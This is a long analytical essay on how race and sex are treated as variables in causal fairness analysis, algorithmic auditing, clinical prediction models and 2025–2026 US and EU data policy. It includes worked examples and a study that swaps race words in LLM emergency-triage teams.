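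At Berkeley, this would mean looking at how the university allocated its places, rather than at the sex on the forms, and asking whether it was fair that the subjects women had been steered towards had the fewest places per applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that it helps to know how committees would treat women in an imaginary world where women applied to maths as often as men. They want to judge a practice in a world where maths is "a male-y thing". Their method would give a university's lawyer a list of facts to argue about, rather than a number to dispute, as Pearl's would. But they do not reach a verdict on Berkeley, and they say that acting on sex is not always wrong, so a moral theory is still needed to decide whether the university acted wrongly.

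### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists have made the causal question into a standard for predictive models. Under counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for every prediction y and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U)=y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U)=y | X=x, A=a).

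U stands for background factors that the group does not affect, and the arrow in the subscript means setting A to a value. Kusner and colleagues use the example of a law school that predicts applicants' first-year grades from their college marks and entrance exam scores. A developer first estimates an applicant's background factors, such as her knowledge, from what the school knows about her. He then sets her race to another value, recalculates her marks and exam score with the causal model's equations, and runs the prediction again. If race affects exam scores in those equations, a predictor that relied on the raw score would fail the test, even though it never used race.

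Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that the developer needs a theory of race before changing a person's race in a counterfactual means anything. They consider three. On the first, races are biological groups, so the change makes sense, but the science is against this theory. On the second, there are no races, so there is nothing to change. On the third, constructivism, history and power created races, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that one probably can't change a category of this kind in a single person while the rest of her stays the same. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may only make sense on the biological theory, which would make it a clear case of reification as mistake.

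Kasirzadeh and Smart also point out that people who evaluate a counterfactual claim must decide which imaginary worlds to compare with ours. In their example, Nora, who is Latina, applies for a mortgage. The claim that she would have got the loan if she weren't Latina can be true or false depending on whether, in the imagined world, she has the same surname, lives on the same street and has parents who went to the same schools. Kasirzadeh and Smart don't want to ban such reasoning, but they give developers a list of questions to answer openly, including what the developers take race to be, whom they consulted about it and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

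The worry about imaginary worlds is sound, but they eliminate the three theories too quickly. They often describe the exercise as changing race while holding everything else equal, whereas Kusner and colleagues recalculate whatever race affects. A constructivist can also describe a change that doesn't rely on biology, in which the same lender receives the same application but thinks Nora is a white woman. It is much easier to work out what the lender would do in that case than what Nora's life would have been like had she been born white.

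### Perceived race as a cause

Kohler-Hausmann's objection concerns whether anyone can describe a change to race that leaves the rest of the model unchanged, not whether people can change their race in practice. Her earlier article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2018), cites a television sketch, "White Like Me", as evidence that the practical problem is not decisive. Pearl and other interventionists, who define a cause by what would happen if something changed it, had already answered the practical worry by saying that researchers need only be able to describe the change, not carry it out.

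*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, a 2021 draft by the philosopher Naftali Weinberger, describes two ways to treat race as something a researcher can change. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of components such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, and a researcher changes one component at a time. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin instead change what the decision-maker believes about a person's race. Weinberger's own proposal, published in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), is that experimenters manipulate a signal of race, such as a name on a job application. He accepts that deciding what counts as such a signal requires sociology and moral judgment, and he considers his account compatible with social constructivism.

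Breaking race into components gives a researcher clear variables, but their effects may not add up to an effect of race. For example, a study that finds employers call back fewer applicants with a particular accent measures an effect of accent. The perception approach keeps the focus on race, because employers and police officers act on the race they take a person to be. But the strength of that perception varies, which is the subject of *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose 2023, *Journal of Economic Literature*).

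Rose, an economist, models a decision-maker who sees a person's characteristics X, such as skin colour, clothes and criminal record. From these she forms a perceived race r(X), which runs from 0 for entirely white to 1 for entirely Black. She then picks the action she values most, given both r(X) and X. Rose defines discrimination as acting on r(X), whether the decision-maker does so out of dislike or because she infers something else from the category. The problem is that the same characteristic can affect her decision both directly and through perceived race. For example, a judge may deny bail because of a criminal record, and the record may also make him see the defendant as Black.

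Experimenters deal with this by using a cue that affects perceived race and has no other bearing on the decision. The cue is usually a name, and employers have contacted applicants with distinctively Black names as much as 30 percent less often. Rose warns that the cue's strength matters and that researchers rarely measure it. Birth records show that about 80 percent of girls named Bria are Black, as are about 80 percent of girls named Tamika. In a survey, though, fewer than 30 percent of people associated Bria with being Black, against almost 90 percent for Tamika. If an employer calls back applicants she believes are Black 10 percentage points less often, an experiment with Bria would show a gap of about 3 points and one with Tamika a gap of about 9. Dividing each gap by the strength of the cue gives 10 points both times. This correction works only if employers infer nothing else relevant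 from the name, but the mothers of girls named Bria were nearly four times as likely to have attended college as the mothers of girls named Tamika.

Rose applies the same reasoning to 1,905 American workers whose wages, skin shade and voices were recorded in a long-running survey. Black workers earned about 25 percent less than white workers. After he adjusted for background, schooling and test scores, the gap was about 5 percent, which seems to leave little room for discrimination. But the adjustments also made the two groups sound more alike. Before them, the share of listeners who classified a voice as Black was 28 percentage points higher for Black workers than for white workers, and afterwards it was 11 points higher. If employers judged race entirely by voice, the adjustments would account for about half the wage gap, not four-fifths as the raw figures suggest. If they judged it by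 skin shade, which the adjustments barely affected, the adjustments would still account for about four-fifths. Rose doesn't know which cues employers use and treats both as imperfect, so his results show how much the estimate depends on the measure of perception, but not how much employers discriminated.

### A badly specified variable

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) answered the perception approach in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They argue that perceiving someone's race is more than noticing skin colour, because it brings in expectations that alter what every other fact about the person means. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to call a shove violent when a Black man gave it than when a white man did.

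Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is a study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who compared the files of Black and white people with the same charges and the same number of earlier arrests. Prosecutors charged the two groups at similar rates, which the researchers saw as evidence that race had little effect on charging. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, a prosecutor who knows how often police arrest Black men may find a clean record more impressive in a Black man than in a white one, even when their files are otherwise the same. Whether equal charging rates are fair then depends on whether prosecutors ought to give that difference any weight, which statistical adjustment can't determine.

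This is a good argument against drawing a moral verdict directly from a causal estimate. It doesn't show that there is nothing to estimate, and they themselves say that empirical tests of discrimination are neither impossible nor misguided. They also accept that what people perceive when they perceive race can be studied empirically, so Rose's call to measure perception would address part of their complaint.

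The case against causal models depends on how researchers specify the variable. "Sex" in the Berkeley diagram can mean at least two things. If it means the word on the form, one could change it for a single applicant without altering what people in the rest of the country think of women and maths, just as one lapsed Catholic doesn't change Catholicism. If it means the whole social status, it has no clear value to set while department choice stays fixed, and an estimate of its direct effect means little. The modularity argument succeeds against models that start with the first meaning and draw conclusions about the second, as when someone concludes from similar admission rates within departments that being a woman put nobody at a disadvantage at Berkeley. It does not refute the narrower finding about the committees. The argument is stronger against predictions about a reformed society, since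 changing department choice across the whole population could alter what committees associate with sex.

### Changing one word in an emergency case

Auditors of language models often use the narrowest variable of all, the word for a person's race. They change that word in a text and compare the model's answers. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) applies this test to teams of models that sort emergency patients by urgency.

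Wang and colleagues turned 120 real hospital visits into written cases, each in five versions that differed only in whether the patient's race was white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or not given. Five copies of the same model each read one version and chose a triage level, from 1 for the most urgent patients to 5 for the least. The copies then read one another's answers over two rounds, and a last step combined them into the team's decision. The study used five models and four arrangements of who could read whom (everyone, a ring, a chain and a hub), and ran each of the 20 set-ups three times. The table compares the Black and white versions. Its first three columns describe the copies' answers before they saw one another's, and the last gives the range of the team's average gap across the four arrangements.

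| Model | Answers that differed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Gap in the team's decision, in triage levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.031–0.064 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.019–0.069 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.039–0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025–0.042 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.039–0.061 |

In all 20 set-ups the team placed the Black version in a more urgent category on average. These models give slightly different answers each time they run, so some answers would have differed by chance, but chance differences should go about equally in both directions. Instead, about four in five changes were towards more urgent care for the Black version. The gaps are small, with a net shift of two to eight triage levels across 120 cases, so a few borderline patients may account for them. Because all 20 set-ups used the same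 cases, their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement across 20 separate samples would have been.

Removing every race word before the last step barely changed the gap, because the copies had already let the word influence the triage levels they passed on. Removing the word from the start does close the gap, because the versions are then identical. In a further run with two of the models, the team's decision differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the copies' 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

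Modularity is not a problem here, because an auditor can change one word and leave the others alone without a theory of race. The result therefore supports the causal claim that replacing "white" with "Black" moved these models towards more urgent triage on these cases. It doesn't show what the models associated with the word. They may have linked it to particular illnesses or to patients whom nurses tend to underrate, or developers may have trained them to avoid neglecting Black patients and overcorrected. In Rose's terms, the word is a strong cue of race, but race may also bear on the decision in other ways, because doctors have long treated it as medical information.

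The swap also can't show whether the difference is unfair. Wang and colleagues regard it as harmful in either direction, because care should depend on what patients need and emergency departments have limited capacity. This is the kind of moral premise Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state, and applying it here assumes that patients with identical records have identical needs. If nurses tend to record lower pain scores for Black patients than for white patients in the same pain, a Black and a white patient with the same score would have different needs, and a slightly more urgent level for the Black patient could be right. For 60 of the cases, Wang and colleagues compared the models' triage levels with those the hospital had recorded, and found the models about equally accurate on both versions. But if the staff who set the hospital's levels made the same error as the nurses, the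 comparison would not reveal it.

A word swap also leaves out everything that happened before someone wrote the record, such as which patients had a regular doctor and how long they waited to come in. A model can pass a word-swap test and still treat groups very differently. COMPAS would pass because it has no race word to change, yet its false positive rate in Broward County was about twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

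## The cases for keeping the categories and for removing them

Defenders of racial categories point out that a company that never records race can't find out whether its model fails one race more often than another. ProPublica, for example, could not have found the racial gap in COMPAS's errors without race labels for the defendants. Opponents want officials and companies to stop sorting people by race, some because they believe races don't exist and others because they think it is wrong to treat anyone as a member of one.

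The debate is easier to follow if we separate auditing from prediction, as American mortgage law does. Federal law requires lenders to record applicants' race so that regulators can look for discrimination, but forbids lenders from considering it when deciding on a loan.

### Finding a gap

Many American hospitals chose patients for extra care using a race-blind algorithm that predicted how much each patient would cost. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score. They found that the Black patients were considerably sicker and that the algorithm selected only about half as many Black patients as it should have, as recounted in *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025). They could not have made this comparison without records of the patients' race.

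Labels can also correct a false belief about a group. People have beliefs about race even without racial statistics, though critics such as Benthall and Haynes worry that the statistics strengthen belief in race. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, reports an example from Paul Starr, coeditor of *The American Prospect*. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton found that death rates were rising among white Americans without a college education. Starr guesses, reasonably, that without race data many people would have assumed that the rise was mostly among minorities.

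Opponents can answer that an auditor doesn't need to ask anyone's race. American lenders generally may not ask car loan applicants their race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has estimated it from borrowers' surnames and addresses. But those estimates rely on census tables showing how many people with each surname, and in each neighbourhood, reported each race. An auditor who uses this method still depends on data that someone else collected using racial categories.

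### Recovering race from other data

Removing race from a model's inputs achieves less when other inputs act as proxies for it, and some proxies are hard to spot. In 2022 the radiologist Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from medical scans. On X-rays the models reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists can't see race in such images, and the team could not fully explain how the models identified it.

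Velichkovska and colleagues, including Gichoya, used much simpler records from intensive-care patients in American hospitals, matched across groups by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their models used only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen). The most carefully tuned model separated Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.74 (844 patients in each group), Hispanic from Black patients with 0.74 (222 in each) and Hispanic from white patients with 0.67 (392 in each). When the researchers matched Black and white patients on exact age, instead of to within five years, the AUC was 0.78.

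They then gave the model one part of the record at a time to see where the information about race came from. These are the results for Black and white patients. The model also had heart and breathing rates in every row except the last.

| What the model saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation from a finger clip | 0.72 |
| Oxygen saturation from a tube in an artery | 0.60 |
| Blood pressure from an arm cuff | 0.64 |
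| Blood pressure from a tube in an artery | 0.63 |
| How often staff took the measurements | 0.57 |

A pulse oximeter measures blood oxygen by shining light through the finger, and skin colour affects the reading. The typical oximeter reading was 99 percent for Black patients and 98 percent for white patients, but measurements from the artery were almost equal, at 97.6 and 97.4 percent. Much of the information about race therefore seems to have come from the device rather than from differences in patients' blood or in how often staff checked on them.

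The study is weaker evidence against race-blind models than it may look. Velichkovska and colleagues trained their models to predict race, whereas a model trained to predict death would learn to infer race only if that improved its predictions. Their models were also wrong about one patient in three, and among patients with heart failure the tuned model did no better than chance. However, a hospital's own model would usually have many more variables than four vital signs, so it would probably recover more information about race.

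It also matters what a model loses when it can't recover race. Write r₀(x) and r₁(x) for the true risk of people with features x in groups 0 and 1. A race-blind model that fits the data well predicts the average of the two, weighted by how likely a person with those features is to belong to each group:

r(x) = P(A=0 | X=x) r₀(x) + P(A=1 | X=x) r₁(x).

If a race-blind model's inputs reveal race exactly, it makes the same predictions as a race-aware model. If they reveal little about race, it treats the two groups alike and misjudges both wherever their true risks differ. Defenders of race-aware models often argue both that race-blind models infer race from other inputs and that leaving race out makes predictions worse. Each can be true of some model, but the more a model's inputs reveal about race, the less accuracy it loses by leaving race out.

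### One threshold for two groups

Suppose a clinic offers a scan to anyone whose risk of a disease is at least 10 percent. It estimates risk by counting risk factors, and each of the two groups has 100 people at each count.

| Risk factors | True risk, group 0 | True risk, group 1 | Race-blind estimate | Clinic's decision | Group with the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 3% | No scan | Neither |
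| One | 6% | 12% | 9% | No scan | Group 1 |
| Two | 8% | 16% | 12% | Scan | Group 0 |
| Three or more | 20% | 40% | 30% | Scan | Neither |

The clinic refuses scans to 100 people in group 1 whose risk is above its threshold, and scans 100 people in group 0 whose risk is below it. Moving the threshold doesn't help. If the clinic lowered it to 9 percent to reach the people in group 1 with one risk factor, it would also scan everyone in group 0 with one risk factor, whose risk is 6 percent.

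A race-aware model would correct all 200 decisions, but the benefit is smaller than that number suggests. A threshold of 10 percent makes sense if the benefit of finding a case is ten times the burden of a scan, so each scan counts as a loss of 1 and each case found as a gain of 10. The net benefit across the 800 people is then 440 with the race-blind model and 480 with the race-aware model. The difference is small because the people whose decisions change all have risks close to 10 percent, where scanning and not scanning are about equally good for them.

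In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk* (2024), Madison Coots and colleagues used American health data to study race-aware formulas for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. When they averaged race out of the formulas, the new estimates were substantially wrong for some racial groups. Yet for each disease, at least 95 percent of people would have had the same decision with or without race, and the rest were near the decision threshold, so the average benefit of including race was small. Coots and colleagues expect the benefit to be larger where a clinic must rank patients for limited places. They also assumed that the race-aware formulas were right, so any error in those formulas would further weaken the case for including race.

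The case for including race is stronger when one group's records are less reliable. Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson made this argument in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), which modeled the risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the American South. Family history is an important predictor, but it predicted cancer less well for Black participants than for white ones, probably because Black participants' family histories were recorded less reliably. A race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race made the predictions more accurate and put more Black people in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

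For example, suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people in each group have a close relative who had the cancer, and that their own risk is 12 percent, while everyone else's is 2 percent. The clinic records every white patient's family history but only half of the Black patients' histories. Of every 1,000 Black patients, 900 then have no affected relative on record, although 100 of those 900 do have one. Their average risk is 3.1 percent, compared with 2 percent for white patients with no affected relative on record. A race-aware model picks up this difference without any assumption that Black people are biologically more prone to the cancer.

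An opponent can reply that the model still can't identify the 100 patients with an affected relative. It raises the estimate for the other 800 unnecessarily and gives the 100 a figure far below their true 12 percent. Asking every patient about their family would be much better. A clinic that started taking full histories but kept the old formula, with its race term, would also overestimate the risk of its Black patients. Zink and colleagues' case is therefore strongest for a clinic that must make decisions now from its existing records.

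### Denying that races exist

Some philosophers object to the race column because they think there are no races for it to record. In *Janus-Faced Race*, Hochman argues that human traits mostly change gradually with distance, so any border between races is largely arbitrary. Traits also vary independently, so a border drawn by one trait won't match a border drawn by another. Forensic anthropologists can sort skulls into the familiar races, but they can sort them into much smaller groups with similar accuracy, and the skulls give no reason to prefer the racial grouping. Some biologists and philosophers keep the word by using "race" for any population that differs from others in how common certain genes are. Hochman objects that this makes the idea trivial, and that geneticists already call such groups "populations".

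Many anthropologists accept all this and say that race is real but social. Hochman rejects that view too. He argues that if races are a kind of social group, too many sorts of groups count as races. He adds that if race is a status other people confer on someone, nobody could ever discover that the category had been empty all along, as people have discovered of other categories. Kaplan makes the point by comparing cocktail parties with witches. A cocktail party is a social invention that really exists, partly because people think of it as a cocktail party. People in seventeenth-century New England suffered because their neighbours thought they were witches, but that belief didn't make them witches. Kaplan believes races are like witches, so he speaks only of racialised populations.

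The debate over whether races exist gives little reason to remove the race column from a dataset. Hochman accepts that racialised groups exist, meaning groups that people mistakenly believe to be races, and thinks they can be a basis for identity and political action. Kaplan notes that Black Americans live about five years less on average than white Americans. He attributes such gaps mainly to how people have treated those they took to be Black, through stress, poverty and the effects passed on to children. A researcher testing that explanation would need to know whom others had treated as Black, and an auditor would need the label for the same reason.

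The case for removing race is stronger where a developer uses it to stand in for ancestry. Americans often think of sickle cell disease as a Black disease, but the gene variant behind it became common among people who lived with malaria in several parts of the world, so people whom Americans would put in different races can have it. Two people recorded as Black can have very different risks if only one has ancestors from a malarial region. A screening model that relied on the race column would overestimate some people's risk and underestimate others'. Kaplan also cites the complaint that doctors' habit of using race for ancestry has held back research on prostate cancer. A defender could still say that a crude predictor is better than none when a hospital hasn't recorded anything more exact, but that is a reason to record ancestry as well.

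### The legal case against classifying by race

The legal argument for removal doesn't depend on whether races are real, because someone can believe they are and still hold that the state must never treat people differently because of them. The Department of Justice (2025) set out the argument when it changed its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Since 1966 those regulations had also covered disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it. The department argues that Congress prohibited only intentional discrimination, and the Supreme Court read the statute that way in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

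The department's constitutional argument bears more directly on predictive models. An organisation may not know about an unintended disparity until it looks for one, so to protect itself it has to count people by race. If it finds a gap, it has a strong incentive to treat some racial groups differently until the gap closes. The department believes that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids this. It quotes an executive order of April 2025 in which President Trump made the same argument, that liability for disparate impact all but obliges people "to consider race and engage in racial balancing".

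If a hospital finds a gap in its care algorithm and adds points to Black patients' scores, it treats two patients with the same records differently because of race, which is what the department objects to. If it instead trains the algorithm to predict illness rather than cost, it applies one formula to everyone. A strict opponent of racial classification might still object to the hospital choosing that formula partly for its effect on Black patients, but very few people would want it to keep using cost as a measure of need once it knew how badly that worked. The legal argument is therefore much stronger against some remedies than against looking for the gap.

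Intentional discrimination can also be hard to find without group labels. An employer who rejects Black applicants because of their race will seldom say so, and the pattern of rejections may be the best evidence. American officials accept this, as the 2026 rules show.

### American rules in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department's change took effect on 10 December 2025. The Department of Commerce (2026) and the Department of Transportation then removed disparate impact from their own Title VI regulations, and the Department of Education (2026) did the same in July 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced its rule on 23 July. The head of its civil rights office said the department would not pressure hospitals, doctors or universities "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*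 (2026), the rule took effect immediately, without prior public comment.

Removing the disparate-impact regulations mainly affects who can object when a hospital's race-blind model serves Black patients worse. In *Sandoval*, the Supreme Court held that private citizens could not sue to enforce the regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies. Once an agency removes them, a patient harmed by the model can rely on Title VI only by showing that someone intended to discriminate. A developer who simply trained an algorithm on costs would rarely have intended that. However, HHS still plans to consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination, so its investigators will still need patients' recorded race.

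Other proposals would reduce the data itself. Since 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, has required large private employers to report the race and sex of their workers. The requirement now applies to those with at least 100 employees (Reed Smith, 2026). On 21 July 2026 the commission voted two to one to propose ending these reports, along with similar ones from unions and state and local governments. According to Grossi, the data cover about 50 million workers. Employers must keep reporting until the commission adopts a final rule (Foley & Lardner, *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting*, 2026).

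In September officials proposed removing the questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. Every census since 1790 has asked about race in some form. The officials argue in the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) that the count exists to divide seats in Congress among the states and "should be colorblind". Schneider (2026) reports in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* that they also say the questions put people's privacy at risk and that a form without them would get more responses. He adds that earlier in the year the administration had banned the privacy protections the bureau used in 2020.

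According to Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, the bureau could still ask about race under the proposal in the American Community Survey, which goes to a sample of households. But Grossi notes that most such surveys depend on the full count to make their samples representative, and that calculating birth and death rates requires the number of people in each group as a denominator. If a survey reaches Hispanic households less often than others, statisticians can correct for this by giving Hispanic answers more weight, but they need to know how many Hispanic people there are.

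The bureau could also fill in race from other government records, and it has not said whether it will. Civil rights advocates told Contreras that this would move the power to decide a person's race from the person to the government. Until 1960 census-takers usually decided by looking, so the change would partly restore the older practice, though the proposal is meant to make the census colour-blind. The change would also remove a check on other records. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith could estimate how often courts and prisons misrecorded race only because they had census answers to compare with the justice files.

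An outside analysis, which Contreras cites, found that 86 percent of 52,424 published comments opposed the proposal as a whole, though commenters are not a representative sample. Comments closed on 2 November. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, wrote that it relies on census data to investigate complaints and win voting-rights cases. Starr thinks the administration is on fairly firm legal ground because in April 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the states' power to use race in drawing election districts. According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), the administration has until 1 April to tell Congress which topics the census will cover, and a new president could reverse the decision in 2029.

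The administration does not apply the colour-blind principle everywhere. Starr observes that the Department of Education now requires colleges to report the race and sex of applicants, admitted students and enrolled students. The department needs that data to check whether colleges still favour some races in admissions. Neither officials who want to enforce colour-blindness nor those who want to find bias against minorities can detect unequal treatment without knowing who belongs to which group.

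### European law

Global Issues' *The Race Question in America's Population Census* (2023) links Europe's reluctance to record race to the recent history of governments using population data to persecute and even exterminate people. In the occupied Netherlands, for example, German officials used registers that recorded religion to find Jews. This objection is separate from the one about reification, because a list of minority members is dangerous in the hands of a hostile government even if everyone involved knows that the category is a human invention.

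European Union data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data, which organisations may use only under listed exceptions. Its drafters were aware of the charge of reification and noted in the preamble that the phrase "racial origin" does not mean the Union accepts theories of separate human races. France goes further, and its Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity could not rest on ethnic origin or race, though researchers could use facts such as a person's place of birth.

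The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and since February 2025 has prohibited systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as an image of the face, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired set of images, so researchers can still build collections of faces labelled by race to test software for bias. Police uses are partly exempt. The ban also does not cover software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, because gender is not on the list.

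The Act as adopted lets developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or judging creditworthiness, use sensitive data in exceptional cases when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They may not pass the data on, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this allowance to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The allowance is in line with the defenders' argument about auditing, but it is not an endorsement of using race as an input.

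Permission to use data on race helps little where nobody has collected any. French researchers often compare people by their parents' nationality or country of birth instead. A bank that audited its lending this way could find discrimination against the children of Senegalese immigrants, but it would miss discrimination against a Black woman whose parents were born in Lyon, because its data would not distinguish her from her white neighbours.

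## Contextual and relational categories, and the methods built on them

Parents' birthplace is a poor category for the French bank's audit, because a loan officer who dislikes Black customers doesn't ask where their parents were born. Some researchers conclude from such cases that the categories need rebuilding. They argue that the groupings that matter depend on who is treating whom, and how, so no single list will work for lending, policing and medicine, let alone in every country. They want relational categories, which are defined by groups' relative positions and treatment of one another in a given setting rather than by a trait each member has. Doh and colleagues hold a version of this view and would replace race with traits such as skin tone and language, chosen place by place.

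The idea is hard to put into practice. A rebuilt category can turn out to be the old one under a new name, and one that is different may be too unfamiliar for a court or regulator to apply.

### Finding groups from patterns of segregation

Sociologists often measure segregation with the dissimilarity index. If wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in area i, and W and B are the totals for the city, the index is

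D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|.

The segregation index is 0 when Black and white residents are distributed across areas in the same proportions, and 1 when no area contains both. To calculate it, someone must first label every resident as Black or white. Benthall and Haynes object to this step and propose inferring the groups from the pattern of segregation instead.

Their method begins with yes-or-no facts about each person that influence how others ascribe race, such as aspects of appearance, class and national origin. An analyst totals each fact across a neighbourhood, scales the totals so that neighbourhoods are comparable, and then uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of facts on which the neighbourhoods differ most. Each person gets a score on that combination, and those above a threshold form a "race-like" group. An auditor can put this group in column A and run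 the usual fairness checks.

Take three invented neighbourhoods with 100 residents each:

| Neighbourhood | Darker skin | Low income | Parent born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Midtown | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Riverside | 90 | 80 | 30 |

The neighbourhoods all have the same number of people with a parent born abroad, so that fact gets no weight. From one neighbourhood to the next, the count for darker skin rises by 40 and the count for low income by 30, so the weights are in the ratio 4 to 3. On the conventional scale, where the squares of the weights add up to 1, this gives

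score = 0.8 × (darker skin) + 0.6 × (low income).

Suppose that 110 of the 300 residents have both darker skin and a low income, 40 have only darker skin, 40 have only a low income and 110 have neither. Their scores are 1.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. A threshold of 1 selects the 110 people with both traits. A threshold of 0.7 selects all 150 people with darker skin, and a threshold of 0.5 adds the 40 with only a low income, making 190. Benthall and Haynes don't say how to choose the threshold, so whoever runs the analysis decides which of these groups the audit will protect.

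The method has two advantages over a race column. If the three neighbourhoods became alike, there would be no differences to analyse and the group would disappear, whereas a race column would stay in the database. An analyst in another country would also get groups that reflect segregation there rather than the American census categories. But the method can only pick out groups that live apart. Men and women share neighbourhoods, so sex would get almost no weight, and the method would miss an employer in the invented city who rejected everyone with a foreign-born parent. Benthall and Haynes sketch a second version that replaces neighbourhoods with pairs of people who know each other, which would help detect groups that live side by side but don't mix.

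Benthall and Haynes had not tested either version, and nobody appears to have published a test since. They suggest collecting racial labels as well and checking how closely the components reproduce them, but it is hard to see what result would vindicate the method. If the components match the labels, the analyst has rebuilt the category that the method was meant to replace. Benthall and Haynes concede that if they don't match, people could argue that the method fails to address racial inequality. They add that a mismatch might reveal a previously unrecognised kind of discrimination, which would be useful regardless of its effect on the debate about race.

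Hanna and colleagues have three objections. One is that race is a way people sort each other, so a measure that replaces it sidesteps the problem. A landlord who turns away a Black tenant is responding to the tenant's perceived race, not to a principal component. They also doubt that a measure of residential segregation will mean much in criminal justice, schools or employment, where race works differently. Finally, they expect people to read race-like groups as races anyway. Geneticists have warned for years that genetic ancestry is not race, but customers of DNA-testing companies still interpret their results as race. This last objection is the most damaging, because the method was mainly meant to avoid strengthening belief in racial categories.

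The proposal also needs a lot of data. In *Understanding Race with AI*, a plain-language version published in Public Books, Benthall and Haynes write that institutions would need regularly updated records of each person's appearance, ancestry, language and social class. They suggest that face-analysis software could read appearance from driving licence photographs and that genealogical databases could supply ancestry. They accept that many people will balk at this and that someone could misuse the data. In the hands of a hostile government, these records would be more dangerous than a race column, because an official could work out race and much else from them.

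A court would struggle with groups defined this way. American civil rights law protects people from discrimination by race and colour, so a claimant would have to persuade a judge that everyone scoring above 0.7 on a statistical component is a racial group. The defendant's expert could then propose a different cutoff, such as 0.5, which would change who belongs to the group.

### Recording race in more than one way

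Hanna and colleagues would keep race but stop treating it as one variable. They adapt a scheme by the sociologist Wendy Roth, who separates several things "race" can mean in a survey and matches each with the outcomes it suits.

| What is recorded | How | Some outcomes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question with no fixed answers | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | Box ticked on a form | Population change, disease rates |
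| Observed race, from appearance | Another person's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public |
| Observed race, from interaction | Another person's judgment after hearing an accent or learning a surname | Discrimination in work and housing |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture and other features | Discrimination, treatment by police and courts |

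Researchers using this approach choose a measure of race based on the mechanism that could produce the disparity. A police officer deciding whether to pull over a passing car may glimpse the driver's face but doesn't know how the driver identifies on the census. If race affects that decision, it does so through the officer's first impression. Once the officer is at the window, the driver's accent and the name on the licence can matter too. How the driver identifies may have more to do with how he votes than with whether the officer searches his car.

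Andrew Penner and Aliya Saperstein tested a version of this with a survey that followed young Americans over several years. According to UC Irvine's *Odds of arrest 3 times higher for people viewed as black* (2015), they compared how nearly 11,000 people described their own race with how an interviewer had classified them. Interviewers classified 33 people as black who did not describe themselves that way. Six years later, the odds of arrest for these 33 were three times those of people who were non-black on both measures. Another 45 described themselves as black when the interviewer did not, and their odds of arrest were indistinguishable from those of the same comparison group. Penner and Saperstein warned against generalising from so few people, and a sample of 45 could easily be too small to show a real difference. The result still fits the mechanism, and an analyst who had only the self-descriptions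 would have counted the 33 as non-black.

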